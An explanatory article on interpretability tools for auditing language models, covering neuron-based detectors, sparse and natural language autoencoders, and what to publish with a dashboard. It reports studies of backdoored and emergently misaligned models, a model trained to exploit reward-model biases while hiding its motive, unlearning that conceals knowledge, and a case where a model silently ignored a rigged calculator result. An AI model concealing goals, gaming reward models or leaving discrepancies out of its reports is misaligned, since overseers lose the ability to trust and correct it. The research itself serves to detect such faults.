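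In the first part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In the second part, they tested whether neurons picked by a Claude agent or a simpler similarity search are useful for safety work. Both methods picked neurons in open-weight models using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readouts of the tokens it promotes. Neither needed labelled examples or a trained dictionary.

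The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Investigators often lack labels at the start, when they don't yet know what kind of harm they are looking for, so a detector that needs none can be useful even if it is less accurate. The neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. These results support using all three kinds of evidence together and shouldn't be credited to the examples alone.

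Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the model it came from. They used models with three kinds of planted fault:

- Backdoors are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger.
- Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general.
- Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, although the outputs seem unrelated to it.

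The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If that is generally true, dashboards made for the original model remain useful for interpreting its finetuned versions, and an investigator can start with the neurons whose weights changed.

They applied the same approach to models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms similar to backdoors. Testing only the model's answers could miss this, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

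### An audit for a hidden objective

Planted faults make good tests because investigators can check their answers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku for an auditing game in which teams searched for its hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as including chocolate in recipes, to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing why.

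*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave this model to AI auditors. Each auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with some combination of four tools: conversation with the model, a sparse autoencoder, search of the training data, and a newer tool that describes activations in words. Instead of just listing the model's strange habits, the agent had to find their root cause, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

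The autoencoder helped agents find individual habits. In their reports, they cited latents such as one for chocolate in recipes, which an examples panel can make easy to recognise. But they found no latent for the idea that connects chocolate to doctors, and the autoencoder did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools. A dashboard describes one unit at a time, so the reader has to work out why two apparently unrelated units belong together.

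The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. In earlier work at Anthropic, auditing agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the synthetic documents, and failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that autoencoders may act mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents. For example, the strongest extracts in the examples panel for a latent about reward-model bias might be passages from the fictitious paper. They trained their own autoencoder only on generic text, which is closer to an audit where nobody knows which documents matter.

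Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents with both mostly searched the later data, because they expected the fault to have arisen late in training.

Success on planted faults may overstate how well these tools work in practice. Narrow training often leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and a fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

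### Describing a whole state in words

The newer tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's state as a few active latents, each of which somebody must interpret. An NLA rewrites the state as a short text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. The researchers train both to reduce the reconstruction error and report the fraction of variance explained:

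FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the true state, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average state, and E means an average over many tokens. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on another Claude model's summaries of text. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

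In the audit, agents with an NLA found the root cause even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, but it did link a habit to the idea behind it, which the sparse autoencoder had failed to do.

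The comparison gives the NLA a slight advantage because, unlike the sparse autoencoder, it started as a copy of the audited model and so had some knowledge of the fictitious paper in its weights. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the wrong layer could miss a concept in the same way.

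NLAs also make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more often right than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An investigator can check a statement about the text by reading the text, but can't check a statement about what the model was thinking in this way. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even an implausible guess, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs, can't be ruled out as an account of the underlying computation. The extracts on a dashboard, by contrast, are real texts with measured activations, though the choice of extracts can mislead.

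NLA descriptions and sparse-autoencoder latents work well together. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers found independent evidence for this by tracing how latents with recognisable meanings influenced the output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 had fired on the original problem, and the model attended more to this earlier answer than to the calculator's result.

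NLAs also require a lot of computation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Latent activations take much less computation, and a dashboard can be reused in every later investigation. Neuronpedia now hosts NLAs for open models alongside its dashboards.

The demand for such tools is growing partly because models reveal less in their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole networks into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its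 causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. Lindsey adds that recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have increased the need for forensic work. Such work often depends on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted. A dashboard can help interpret a unit that was active at that moment, but it can't show which units matter.

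### What to publish with a dashboard

When a dashboard supports a finding about a model, other researchers need enough information to reproduce the activations and repeat the test. Besides the corpus and the rule for choosing examples, it helps to publish:

- **The full source of each extract.** A document identifier and a token position let readers restore the missing context. Printing the activation that the extract produces on its own, beside the original value, would also show at once whether the cause lies outside the window.
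- **The exact unit.** This means the model version, the layer and the place within it, the autoencoder's weights and any rescaling of the activations.
- **The basis of the firing rate.** SAEfarer counts documents, whereas most dashboards count tokens. A latent that fires at random on one token in 1,000 fires somewhere in about 5 per cent of 50-token documents, so the two figures can differ by a factor of 50.
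- **The origin of each description.** Readers need to know which model wrote it, by what method and from which examples. Neuronpedia prints the method and the model beside each description.
- **The search that led to the unit.** Readers should know how many units the investigator considered, what the ranking measured and whether the test used new prompts.
- **The predictions and their results.** These should include the near misses that activated the unit unexpectedly.
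- **The details of any steering.** The strengths, the results for random directions and the effects on unrelated behaviours all help readers to judge whether the unit has the role its name suggests.

All of this should be available as data files as well as on the page, so that another researcher or an agent can rerun the extracts, draw a fresh sample and try prompts the original investigator didn't think of.
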